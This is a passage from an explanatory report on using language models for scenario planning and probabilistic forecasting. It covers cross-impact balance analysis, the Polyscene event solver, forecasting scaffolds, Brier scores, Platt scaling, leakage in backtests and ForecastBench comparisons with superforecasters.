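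This approach does the most to make scenarios relevant and challenging, because each new one contradicts something managers believe. People also did the combining, while the models helped with research beforehand and writing afterwards. To check the results, Fazer had outside experts review the descriptions, and Unum's team read the original documents the model had pointed to. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. These estimates don't cover the rest of the exercise, and two of the four people who wrote the article work for the companies it describes.

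*Outsmarting uncertainty*, Queensland University of Technology's summary of a government pilot, reports a bigger saving. Staff hours fell by 60 to 70%, and the team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. The summary does not compare quality, and the extra scenarios are an improvement only if they differ from the others.

A foresight practitioner at the British Red Cross got much less out of the models. *Humans and machines, imagining futures together*, published by IARAN, a foresight network for aid organisations, describes how the practitioner tried to write scenarios for Britain's cost-of-living crisis with 2023 chatbots. When the practitioner asked directly for scenarios, Bing offered a crisis that improves, one that stabilises and one that worsens. Five chatbots then rated 42 drivers for impact and uncertainty. Bing skipped four drivers, Claude skipped one, and the five disagreed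 with one another. Most of the ratings were still surprisingly sensible, and the practitioner added them up to find the critical drivers.

In the next step, Claude's hypotheses about how each driver could change were of little use, so the practitioner discarded them, wrote new ones and combined them by hand. ChatGPT later turned the practitioner's hypotheses into four scenarios, and one of these, "The 'Green' Dystopia", shows how a model can weaken good material. In it, energy security improves but brings trade-offs, green jobs appear while others vanish, and cheap solutions relieve the affordability crisis somewhat. Nearly every sentence balances a gain against a loss, so it is hard to tell what makes this future a dystopia or what a charity should do differently because of it.

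Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, in *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (2024), tried using GPT-4 to judge scenarios. They had results from a 2021 Delphi study in which 20 experts rated 23 short scenarios about the office of the future from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely). In one scenario, people hold team meetings in self-driving cars on the way to work. In 2023 they had GPT-4 rate the same scenarios in 20 roles, such as architect, office planner and science fiction author.

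The experts' and the model's average ratings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.64 across the 23 scenarios (1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together). But the experts disagreed with each other far more than the 20 roles did, with an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.13 per scenario, compared with 0.47 for the model. The experts chose "very unlikely" 41 times, and the model chose it once in 420 ratings. Adding background to the prompt lowered the correlation to 0.45. When the researchers told the model to answer as a particular named expert, its ratings barely correlated with that person's (0.11). A planner could use such a panel as a rough second opinion on the average rating, but it won't reproduce the disagreement that makes it useful to convene experts.

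Mueller and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write three more interesting and speculative variations on each of ten scenarios. Two researchers rated the 30 variations, and both found eight at least innovative. In 70% of cases, though, they rated the variation as more likely than the experts had rated the original. The comparison is loose because different people rated the two versions, but it suggests that asking a model to speculate doesn't reliably make a scenario more challenging.

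### Scoring pairs of drivers

In all these cases, people judged consistency by reading and discussing the material. Cross-impact balance analysis uses arithmetic to test a combination of driver states for consistency before anyone writes a story about it. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains the method, in which experts take the drivers in pairs and score how strongly each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually from −3 to +3.

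Take three drivers from the Borås box, simplified to two states each. The scores here are invented for illustration:

| Effect of | on recycling | on burning | on simple products | on complex products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap energy | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive energy | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple products | +2 | −2 | | |
| Complex products | −2 | +2 | | |
| Recycling | | | +1 | −1 |
| Burning | | | −1 | +1 |

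Energy has rows but no columns, because neither product design nor one city's waste has much effect on energy prices.

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores each state receives from the other drivers. Suppose energy is expensive, products are simple and the city recycles its waste. Recycling receives −3 from expensive energy and +2 from simple products, for a total of −1. Burning receives +3 and −2, for a total of +1. Burning has the higher total, so the combination with recycling contradicts the experts' judgements.

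A combination is consistent when no driver has another state with a higher total. In symbols, let *C*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *l*) be the score that state *k* of driver *i* gives to state *l* of driver *j*, and let *z*ᵢ be the state of driver *i* in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, for every driver *j* and each of its states *l*:

Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

Three of the eight combinations pass: recycling with simple products and cheap energy, and burning with complex products at either energy price. None combines complex products with recycling, yet both groups of managers in Borås chose that pair. They could still have been right if, for instance, a ban on burning plastic kept recycling high despite complex products, but then the ban would be a driver and belong in the box. Scoring the pairs would have revealed the contradiction before ChatGPT wrote a story that left half of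 it out.

The result depends on the scores. If expensive energy has only a weak effect (−1 on recycling and +1 on burning), the combination of expensive energy, recycling and simple products also passes, bringing the total to four. A few such changes are worth trying before rejecting a scenario that somebody finds interesting.

Weimer-Jehle's example has five acquaintances who influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations. Only two of these are consistent, and in both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion although neither directly influences the other. People easily miss such indirect effects when they read a story from start to finish.

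With fifteen drivers of three states each, the method needs 1,890 scores, nine for each of the 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of drivers. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to supply the scores for a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050. This one model played five experts who debated each item, agreed on a score and stated how confident they were. A program then ran many simulations with randomly altered scores, making larger changes where confidence was low. Readers can look up the reasons for a score in the full transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words.

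This makes the method practical, but the consistency check then depends on the model's scores. The arithmetic can detect combinations that contradict those scores, but not errors in the scores themselves. When a model plays five experts, their answers may also agree too closely, as GPT-4's did across its 20 roles. Ross and Ross warn that a consistent combination doesn't guarantee a coherent story. A reasonable compromise is to let a model propose the scores and have people review the few that decide which combinations pass.

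### Searching for sequences of events

Cross-impact balance shows which states are consistent with each other, but not how the world reaches them. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, searches for whole sequences of events without using a language model. An analyst writes down the starting situation, the events that could happen, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. A solver, a program that finds solutions to a set of logical rules, then searches the possible sequences up to a fixed number of events.

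The researchers illustrate this with a toy version of the 1973 oil crisis that has five possible events: a war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, the oil producers impose an embargo, their cartel splits, and the American economy grows. Some events depend on others; for example, the resupply requires a war, and the embargo requires the resupply. There are 14 possible sequences of at most three events, including the one in which nothing happens. Only two meet all the criteria. In one, war leads to resupply and then to an embargo, and in the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

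To get there, the researchers had to turn each of the five criteria into a rule:

- For plausibility, every actor must have a reason for what it does, and the events must connect with each other.
- For consistency, certain facts may never hold together, such as an embargo by a divided cartel.
- For relevance, something the organisation cares about must end up different from how it began.
- For challenge, at least one driver must end in a state that the organisation did not expect.
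- For variety, the program keeps only one sequence for each combination of final driver states.

These rules cover only part of what the words they stand for mean, so a story can pass the test for challenge without surprising any of the participants.

### Polyscene's six countries

The main case covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can end up at war or at peace, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 outcomes. A script set up the situation of 1 January 2021 from machine-coded news reports, economic figures and tables that the researchers maintained by hand. The countries had 65 types of action, from public statements to massing forces and fighting. With at most five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes, each with its own narrative:

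| Wars at the end of the narrative | Did these pairs fight by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Yes |
| Iran–United States | Yes |
| Iran–Ukraine | No |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | Only Iran–United States |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | Yes, both |
| Russia–United States | No |
| Iran–United States and Russia–United States | Only Iran–United States |
| Russia–Ukraine | Yes |

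Five pairs go to war in at least one narrative, and three of them fought within five years. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024 and 2025, and Iran and the United States did so in June 2025. The ten pairs that stayed at peace in every narrative did not fight. Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would have had about a 2% chance of including all three that fought.

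A fairer comparison than random picks would be the five wars that a well-informed analyst would have named in January 2021. Such an analyst would have known that Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014. The starting data also listed Iran as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States. In Polyscene, a hostile pair needs only a mobilisation and a strike to be at war, so it is unsurprising that all three of these pairs appear in the table.

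The endings also match history better than the stories that lead to them. In the narrative that ends with war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia. In the simplest narrative of war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in fact the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. None of the eight outcomes combines the war in Ukraine with another war, although in reality it overlapped with both of the others. Five events are too few to produce such a combination, but with seven the program finds the war in Ukraine together with the one between Iran and the United States.

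### What the shipping case missed

The second case asks how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. Its three drivers are whether the route is closed, whether container lines divert their ships and whether the manufacturer stops a production line. The narratives for the Suez Canal include the diversion of ships away from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts and materials were late. Polyscene's rules allow a stop only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is already more than five events.

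The Panama Canal narrative has the right outcome but the wrong cause. In the narrative, a blockage sends ships through the Strait of Magellan. The real cause was a drought, and the shipping line Maersk moved one service's cargo across Panama by rail. No narrative could include a railway because the researchers hadn't listed one among the possible responses.

Even the successes mean little. With production stops out of reach, only two yes-or-no drivers remain, whether the route closes and whether ships divert, which gives four possible outcomes. The rule for challenge removes the outcome in which the route stays open and no ships divert. Polyscene returned the other three for every route, so any closure or diversion was bound to match one of them.

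Hindsight weakens both cases further. The researchers already knew which wars had happened when they chose the six countries, wrote the 65 types of action and decided what each one requires. Such knowledge can influence dozens of small choices without anyone intending it. They took some precautions. They used weeks from 2020 to set the thresholds for reading the conflict data. They left the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, out of their count of successes because they had used it to decide when a route counts as closed. They also present the comparison with later events as an illustration, not a separate test.

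The conflict case shows that explicit rules can reduce thousands of outcomes to a handful that includes the ones that mattered, but not that rules written in 2021 would have done the same. The researchers could test this by publishing a new set of rules now and waiting to see what happens. In the meantime, a planner can still use such a program to check whether a sequence of events makes sense, have a language model write it up as a story, and check that the story includes every event.

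### Blind comparisons with expert-written scenarios

Very few studies have had people rate model-written and expert-written scenarios without knowing which was which. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) comes closest. Kozachek drew 1,080 one-sentence scenarios from reports by public institutions, had the three models write similar ones, and asked 42 experts to say whether a person or a machine had written each sentence in a sample of 20. The experts labelled the models' sentences as human more often than the human-written ones. However, the human sentences may have read oddly because they were condensed from longer reports, and sounding human is not one of the five criteria.

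The models in that study also struggled to make scenarios differ by date. When Kozachek asked GPT-3.5 for scenarios about ecology in Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050, it gave the same sentence about hydrogen for all three years. GPT-4 changed the wording but repeated the same idea. A newer model may do better, and planners can quickly check this by asking for the same scenario at two dates.

Other studies have collected ratings of model-written scenarios without comparing them with human-written ones. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers rated 450 model-written scenarios about the risks of AI agents in their own jobs, giving them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.7 for usefulness. A second model rated the full collection of 8,356 scenarios and gave averages of 4.8 and 3.4. The workers and the model differed most on novelty, so a team that uses a model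 to pick the most original scenarios may get a different selection than its own staff would choose.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) compares models with human experts on military campaign plans, not scenarios. A specially built model scored 8.4 on average and the experts 7.9, while the general-purpose models scored lower, GPT-4 at 6.7 and Claude 2 at 6.9. Skill at writing campaign plans may not carry over to scenarios, because a plan sets out how one side should reach its goal, while a scenario describes a world the organisation didn't choose. The blind raters in the study by Fröhling and colleagues judged single risks rather than stories.

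None of these studies compares full-length scenarios by current models with those of experienced scenario writers on all five criteria. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Two teams could work from the same box and brief, one with a model and one without, and managers from the organisation could rate the results without knowing their source. They would need to rate each set as a whole as well as each scenario, because models tend to repeat their ideas, which a reader can't notice from one scenario alone.

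## How a language-model forecasting system produces a probability

Readers of a set of scenarios eventually ask how likely the bad one is. Nobody can judge a whole scenario true or false, but many of its events can become forecasting questions. A language model alone can answer such a question in seconds, but a forecasting system takes minutes because the program around the model, called a scaffold, puts it through several extra steps.

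### From a question to a first estimate

Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one forecast from start to finish. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The blogger asked a system built by FutureSearch for the probability that Americans would have half as many such infections by 2040.

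The first step is to check the question's wording, which was ambiguous here. "Half as many colds" could mean fewer infections in total or fewer people who catch one in a given year. The United States also has no routine count of colds, and the pandemic distorts the figures from 2020 onwards. These measurement problems are a reason to rewrite the question, but the system's answer listed them as a reason for a low probability. A better version of the question would name a survey, an age group and a baseline year before 2020.

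The system then split the work among three subagents, copies of the model with narrower tasks. Within two minutes, they had read 16 websites. One subagent was researching whether a standard for cleaning indoor air could be widely adopted in homes. By the end, the list of sources had grown to 212.

Some of those sources helped the system estimate the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Nobody has ever halved the number of colds, so the system used the nearest precedents. Fifty years of work on vaccines had failed, and the most common cold viruses declined only modestly during the COVID lockdowns, then rebounded quickly.

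The reasons for and against formed a chain of conditions. With invented numbers, the chain might be: a treatment works (35%), regulators approve it in time (60%), enough people use it for a mild illness (40%), and somebody can measure the result (80%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions being met, so the probability of all four is 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 7%. Chains like this can easily give too low an estimate, because each added condition lowers the result and other routes to the same outcome get overlooked.

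FutureSearch's actual answer was also 7%. It took five minutes and cost $8. A second company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. The two systems may well have used many of the same articles, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### The reasoning step in the Metaculus prompt

Metaculus enters its own bots in its forecasting tournaments and publishes the prompt they use. The prompt casts the model as "a professional forecaster interviewing for a job" and supplies the question, some background, the exact criteria for a Yes, a summary of recent news and today's date. Before it answers, the model has to write down:

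1. how much time is left until the outcome is known
2. what the outcome would be if nothing changed
3. a short scenario that ends in No
4. a short scenario that ends in Yes

The prompt then includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". The model gives a probability between 0 and 100% on the last line of its answer.

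The model gives its reasons before the number because each word it writes depends on the ones before it. If the number came first, the reasons could only justify it. The reminder suits the questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 tournament resolved No. The prompt also states that nothing has yet satisfied the criteria, because bots sometimes treat an open question as settled and answer with near certainty. Metaculus runs the prompt five times per question, combines the five answers and submits the result.

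### What the Brier score rewards

A forecast of 0.8 has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% should therefore expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 95% or retreating to 65% would both raise the expected score to about 0.18. In general, someone who answers *p* when the true chance is *q* can expect:

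*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. An error of a few percentage points adds very little to the score. For example, answering 70% when the true chance is 78% adds less than 0.007, so differences in score between good systems tend to look tiny.

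### Averaging several forecasts

The same model gives different answers to the same question, because it picks its words partly at random and may find different articles each time. Averaging the answers removes some of this noise. Suppose two runs give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while a single forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625. If the event doesn't happen, the two runs average 0.585 and the single forecast scores 0.5625. The improvement is 0.0225 in both cases, which is the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging therefore helps most when the runs disagree, and it doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

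Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of averaging forecasts in AIA Forecaster, a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents, by default all running OpenAI's o3 model, research each question separately. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, a single run had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1182, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. The gap implies that a run typically differed from the mean by six or seven percentage points. On another set of questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

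They also had a model read all ten answers and choose a final number. This scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A different kind of supervisor did better, scoring 0.1125. It lists the points on which the agents disagree, searches for facts that could settle them, and replaces the mean only if it reports high confidence in the change.

Combining different bots also helps, but only if the bots are good. Metaculus compares teams of bots with its Pros by scoring each question as 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), using the probabilities assigned to the outcome that occurred. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the following season's ten best bots scored −0.26 combined, while all 274 bots combined scored −12.08.

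### Correcting forecasts that are too cautious

Platt scaling stretches forecasts away from 50% or pulls them towards it:

*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit *p* + *b*)

The logit of *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log odds back into a probability. When *b* is 0, a value of *a* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a value between 0 and 1 pulls them toward it. Changing *b* moves all forecasts up or down.

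A forecast of 0.70 has odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and the logarithm of those odds is 0.847. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, this becomes 1.5 × 0.847 = 1.271, and the adjusted forecast is σ(1.271) = 0.78.

Alur and colleagues set *a* to √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. Using this value lowered the score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Changing the prompt had little effect on the same problem.

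They suspect that models hedge because of how companies train them. People rate a model's answers, training favours the answers they prefer, and they may prefer cautious ones. In one example, o3 calculated that a 14-year-old swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then settled on 97% for the month to cover unknown risks. This example isn't very convincing evidence of undue caution, since the month included the Paris Olympics. The improvement across 498 questions is much better evidence.

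Averaging can also make a forecast too cautious. If two runs start from even odds and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%, their mean is 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 5.4) and say 84%.

Not every model is too cautious. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes evidence from prediction markets that leading models are overconfident, especially those that reason at length. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in either direction when it averaged the football forecasts of seven model versions. If a system's 70% forecasts already come true 70% of the time, raising them to 78% worsens its score by 0.007, the same amount by which it would improve the score if they came true 78% of the time.

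The safest course is to fit *a* and *b* to a system's own past forecasts, if there are enough of them. Metaculus did this with bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, and the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Values fitted to other data are less reliable. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the Brier score was 0.1104, which was better than with no correction but worse than with the fixed value.

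The correction needs the most care with rare events. With *a* = 1.5, the 7% forecast about colds becomes 2%. If colds don't halve, the Brier score improves by less than 0.005, which hardly anyone would notice in an average. But a planner may treat a one-in-fourteen risk very differently from a one-in-fifty risk.

Many systems cap their final probabilities, for example at 1% and 99%. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, answering 99.9% instead of 99% gains about 0.9 points if the event happens and loses about 230 if it doesn't. One misread question at 99.9% can therefore cancel the gains from hundreds of others. Under the Brier score, the same mistake only raises the penalty from 0.980 to 0.998, so a cap that helps in a tournament may do little elsewhere.

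### What each part adds

Alur and colleagues tested the parts of their system one at a time on the ForecastBench questions:

| Part | Brier score without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Search directed by the agents | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten runs instead of one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor instead of a plain mean | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

The supervisor's contribution is doubtful. The complete system's reported score was 0.1076, the same as that of the plain mean after Platt scaling, which suggests that the supervisor added nothing once the forecasts had been scaled. On a harder set of questions, the system scored 0.1242 without the supervisor in one test and 0.1258 with it in another.

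The complete system's scores were:

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | o3 alone | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set (498) | 0.108 | 0.122 | Superforecasters: 0.111 |
| ForecastBench, August 2025 set (602) | 0.110 | 0.126 | Superforecasters: 0.115 |
| Prediction-market questions in the original set (76) | 0.075 | 0.110 | Market price: 0.097 |
| MarketLiquid (1,610) | 0.126 | 0.132 | Market price: 0.111 |

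The third row has few questions, and the system had access to the market price for them. MarketLiquid covers politics, economics and technology, and its 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each at five dates. The market price scored better than the system on MarketLiquid, but a weighted average of roughly one-third system forecast and two-thirds market price scored 0.106, better than either alone. The near-tie with superforecasters depends on how well the researchers kept later news out of the search results.

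Search matters far more than the first table suggests. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on markets that were still open. On the 64 that soon closed, it scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. The original ForecastBench questions date from July 2024, only months after o3's training text ended. By August 2025 the model's knowledge was more than a year out of date.

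The way a system searches also affects its accuracy. Earlier studies found that search didn't help, but they typically had the model write a few queries at the start and then gave it the results. Agents that chose each query after reading the last result did better with both search services tested. Some earlier studies also put the market price in the prompt, and a price already reflects much of the news. On the 76 market questions, a model with the price but no search scored 0.103, worse than the price alone at 0.096. With search and no price, it scored 0.085. This suggests that search could help an organisation forecast questions about its own business, which have no market price, though these may be harder to research.

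The best evidence on which model to use comes from Metaculus, which gave the same prompt to many models in spring 2026. Metaculus scores each bot against its rivals, so 0 is average. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points per question when set to reason at length, but scored only 4.6 at its standard setting. Longer reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs Metaculus tested, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. Newer models aren't always better. GPT-5.2 scored slightly below GPT-5.1, and in the AIA Forecaster, GPT-5 did clearly worse than the older o3. No clear winner emerged among eleven bots that used the same model with different search arrangements.

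Metaculus also estimated how much a good scaffold helps. In its fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a bot that ran the same model with only the basic prompt by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the lead equalled six to twelve months of progress, or about nine. An average scaffold helps less, because these were the five best bots and they probably had some luck. But several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that nine months had become an underestimate. Metaculus's best bot with only the basic prompt finished second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

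### What surveys of bot makers can show

All of these comparisons except the last changed only one part of a system. Metaculus also surveys the people who build bots and looks for habits that correlate with high scores. These correlations are much weaker evidence, because a builder who calculates base rates probably does many other things well.

After the fall 2025 tournament, 39 bot makers responded to a Metaculus survey, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, score had a correlation of +0.48 with capping and +0.38 with rigorous use of base rates. Across 42 bots in the spring 2026 survey, the correlations were −0.03 for capping and +0.02 for base rates. The highest of the 33 correlations in that survey was +0.42, for using GPT-5.4 as the final model, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

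Contrary to the experiments, makers who averaged several forecasts did slightly worse (−0.19), as did those who made their forecasts more extreme (−0.30). The result for averaging may mean little, because most makers average and the few who don't are unusual. The result for more extreme forecasts fits the evidence that some newer models are overconfident, although makers may also have applied the adjustment badly. One maker finished 20th in the fall with a simple bot, then made its forecasts more extreme, blended them with the crowd's forecast, added several other steps, and dropped to about 63rd. The maker advised adding one thing at a time and testing it.

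### Cost per question

In fall 2025, the most successful prize-winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower half of the winners spent about $0.50. Winners averaged about 28 model calls per question, while other entrants averaged seven. In spring 2026, cost was only weakly related to score (+0.17).

These costs are trivial for a single question but add up with regular monitoring. A planner who draws 50 questions from a set of scenarios and updates them every week for a year needs 2,600 forecasts, which cost about $3,600 at $1.40 each, or about $21,000 at FutureSearch's $8.

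### Training on resolved questions

A small model that forecasts as well as a large one would cost less to run, and several teams have tried to train one on questions with known outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a typical method, using the open model Qwen3-32B. The model makes four separate attempts at a question, each with its own reasoning and probability. Once the outcome is known, a program scores each attempt by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome, and compares that score with the average of the four.

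Suppose the attempts gave 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happened. Their log scores are −0.69, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22, which average −0.45. Training then makes the reasoning behind the last two attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the first two less likely. Training on a single event can reward a lucky guess, but over many questions, overconfident attempts lose more than they gain. On Metaculus questions kept out of training, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.179. A related model seven times its size scored 0.211 without this training.

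In that method the model learns to reason from information it receives. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained the model to search. The model, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, looked up its own evidence for more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. During training, its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25 and its calibration improved by 30 to 40%. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. A difference of 0.002 on so few questions is effectively a tie, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, but it is still useful to match a leading model of the previous year so cheaply.

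Training needs many questions, and people write them slowly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) introduced a way to generate them from daily news. *AlphaBet* (2026) applied this approach to articles from five news outlets to produce 52,183 questions. For *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), researchers used a model to write questions that readers of about 800 websites might ask, and added others from prediction markets. They wrote the questions for the reward stage before training and resolved them afterwards, and they finished training before the first test question opened, which leaves little room for leakage.

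Nearly all of this material concerns the very near future, because a question about 2040 can't supply a reward until 2040. The questions written for the 800 websites resolve within three to seven days, and the median training question in *AlphaBet*'s own collection has an eight-day horizon.

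## How accurate the forecasts are

The best evidence on accuracy comes from live tests, in which forecasters answer questions about events that haven't happened yet. By late 2026 there were enough of these tests to compare the leading systems with some of the best human forecasters. Backtests, which use questions about past events, are quicker, but their scores are hard to trust because information about the outcomes can leak to the model.

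### Why backtests can flatter a model

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* points out that when a model is asked to forecast an event covered in its training data, it is hard to tell whether the model is predicting the outcome or recalling it. For example, a tester in late 2026 might ask a current model how likely it was, as of January 2021, that Russia would invade Ukraine within two years. The model's training data would include many articles about the war.

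Testers often try to keep a model from using its knowledge of later events with an instruction such as "Today is 15 January 2021. Ignore everything you know about later events." The instruction doesn't remove that knowledge. Training stored the invasion of Ukraine in the same parameters as everything else the model learned about the country, so it can't be switched off separately. The model may leave the invasion out of its answer but still list troop movements as its top reason, because they turned out to matter. It may also overcorrect and answer 3% where a forecast made without knowledge of the invasion would have been 10%. The tester can't tell from the answer which of these happened.

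Search causes leakage too. A news page from 2021 may carry a headline or link added in 2023, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of the attention it got later. Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. In February 2021 hardly anyone would have asked whether a container ship would block the Suez Canal in March, so including this question in a backtest strongly suggests that one did.

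A small amount of leakage can change how a system compares with human forecasters. Suppose a system would have a Brier score of 0.120 (lower is better) without leakage, but it had access to the answers to one question in ten and scores almost zero on those. Its backtest score would be about 0.9 × 0.120 = 0.108. Superforecasters scored 0.111 on the questions that Alur and colleagues used to test their system, so this leakage would be enough to move a system from behind them to ahead of them.

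Testers can restrict a backtest to events after the model's training text ends and block newer articles from the search. This helps, but it leaves fewer questions, and testers have to start again with each new model. Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers is safer.

### ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute runs ForecastBench, which it describes as the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. The benchmark has two types of question:

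- A program generates dataset questions by filling in templates with data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. One might ask whether a share price will be higher on a given date than it is today.
- Market questions come from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Many of them concern one-off events.

The institute considers market questions in some ways a better test of humanlike skill, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which language models are particularly good at.

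The top system was Cassi AI's, which uses several models to forecast and another to analyse their reasoning. Neither it nor systems from xAI and Google DeepMind could be statistically distinguished from the superforecasters. The researchers calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The figure was 41% for Cassi's system, 16% and 15% for two from xAI, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually want a figure under 5% before they call a difference real. But noisy data can hide a real difference, so 14% is fairly weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good.

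The results differ by type of question. By May, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions and includes new systems after about ten days. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It added that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI because the margins of error overlap so much.

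### A human baseline from July 2024

The extrapolation is necessary because the people and the current systems answered different questions. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data and code, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had resolved, and together these counted for as much in the overall score as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

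To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same questions. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on much newer questions, is slightly better at −0.0220, but the uncertainty is far larger than the gap. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi.

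The sharpest criticism came in *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the answer. Good Judgment objects that the human score was fixed at one point in time, while AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

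Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. The market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases can settle both. Decision makers tend to ask the company about emerging risks and new geopolitical situations, where there is less data.

Some superforecasters had made similar points before the July result. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes respondents who thought beating the benchmark would mean little. One noted that many AI systems are tested every two weeks, and "given enough evaluations, eventually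 one will fall under this mark by chance".

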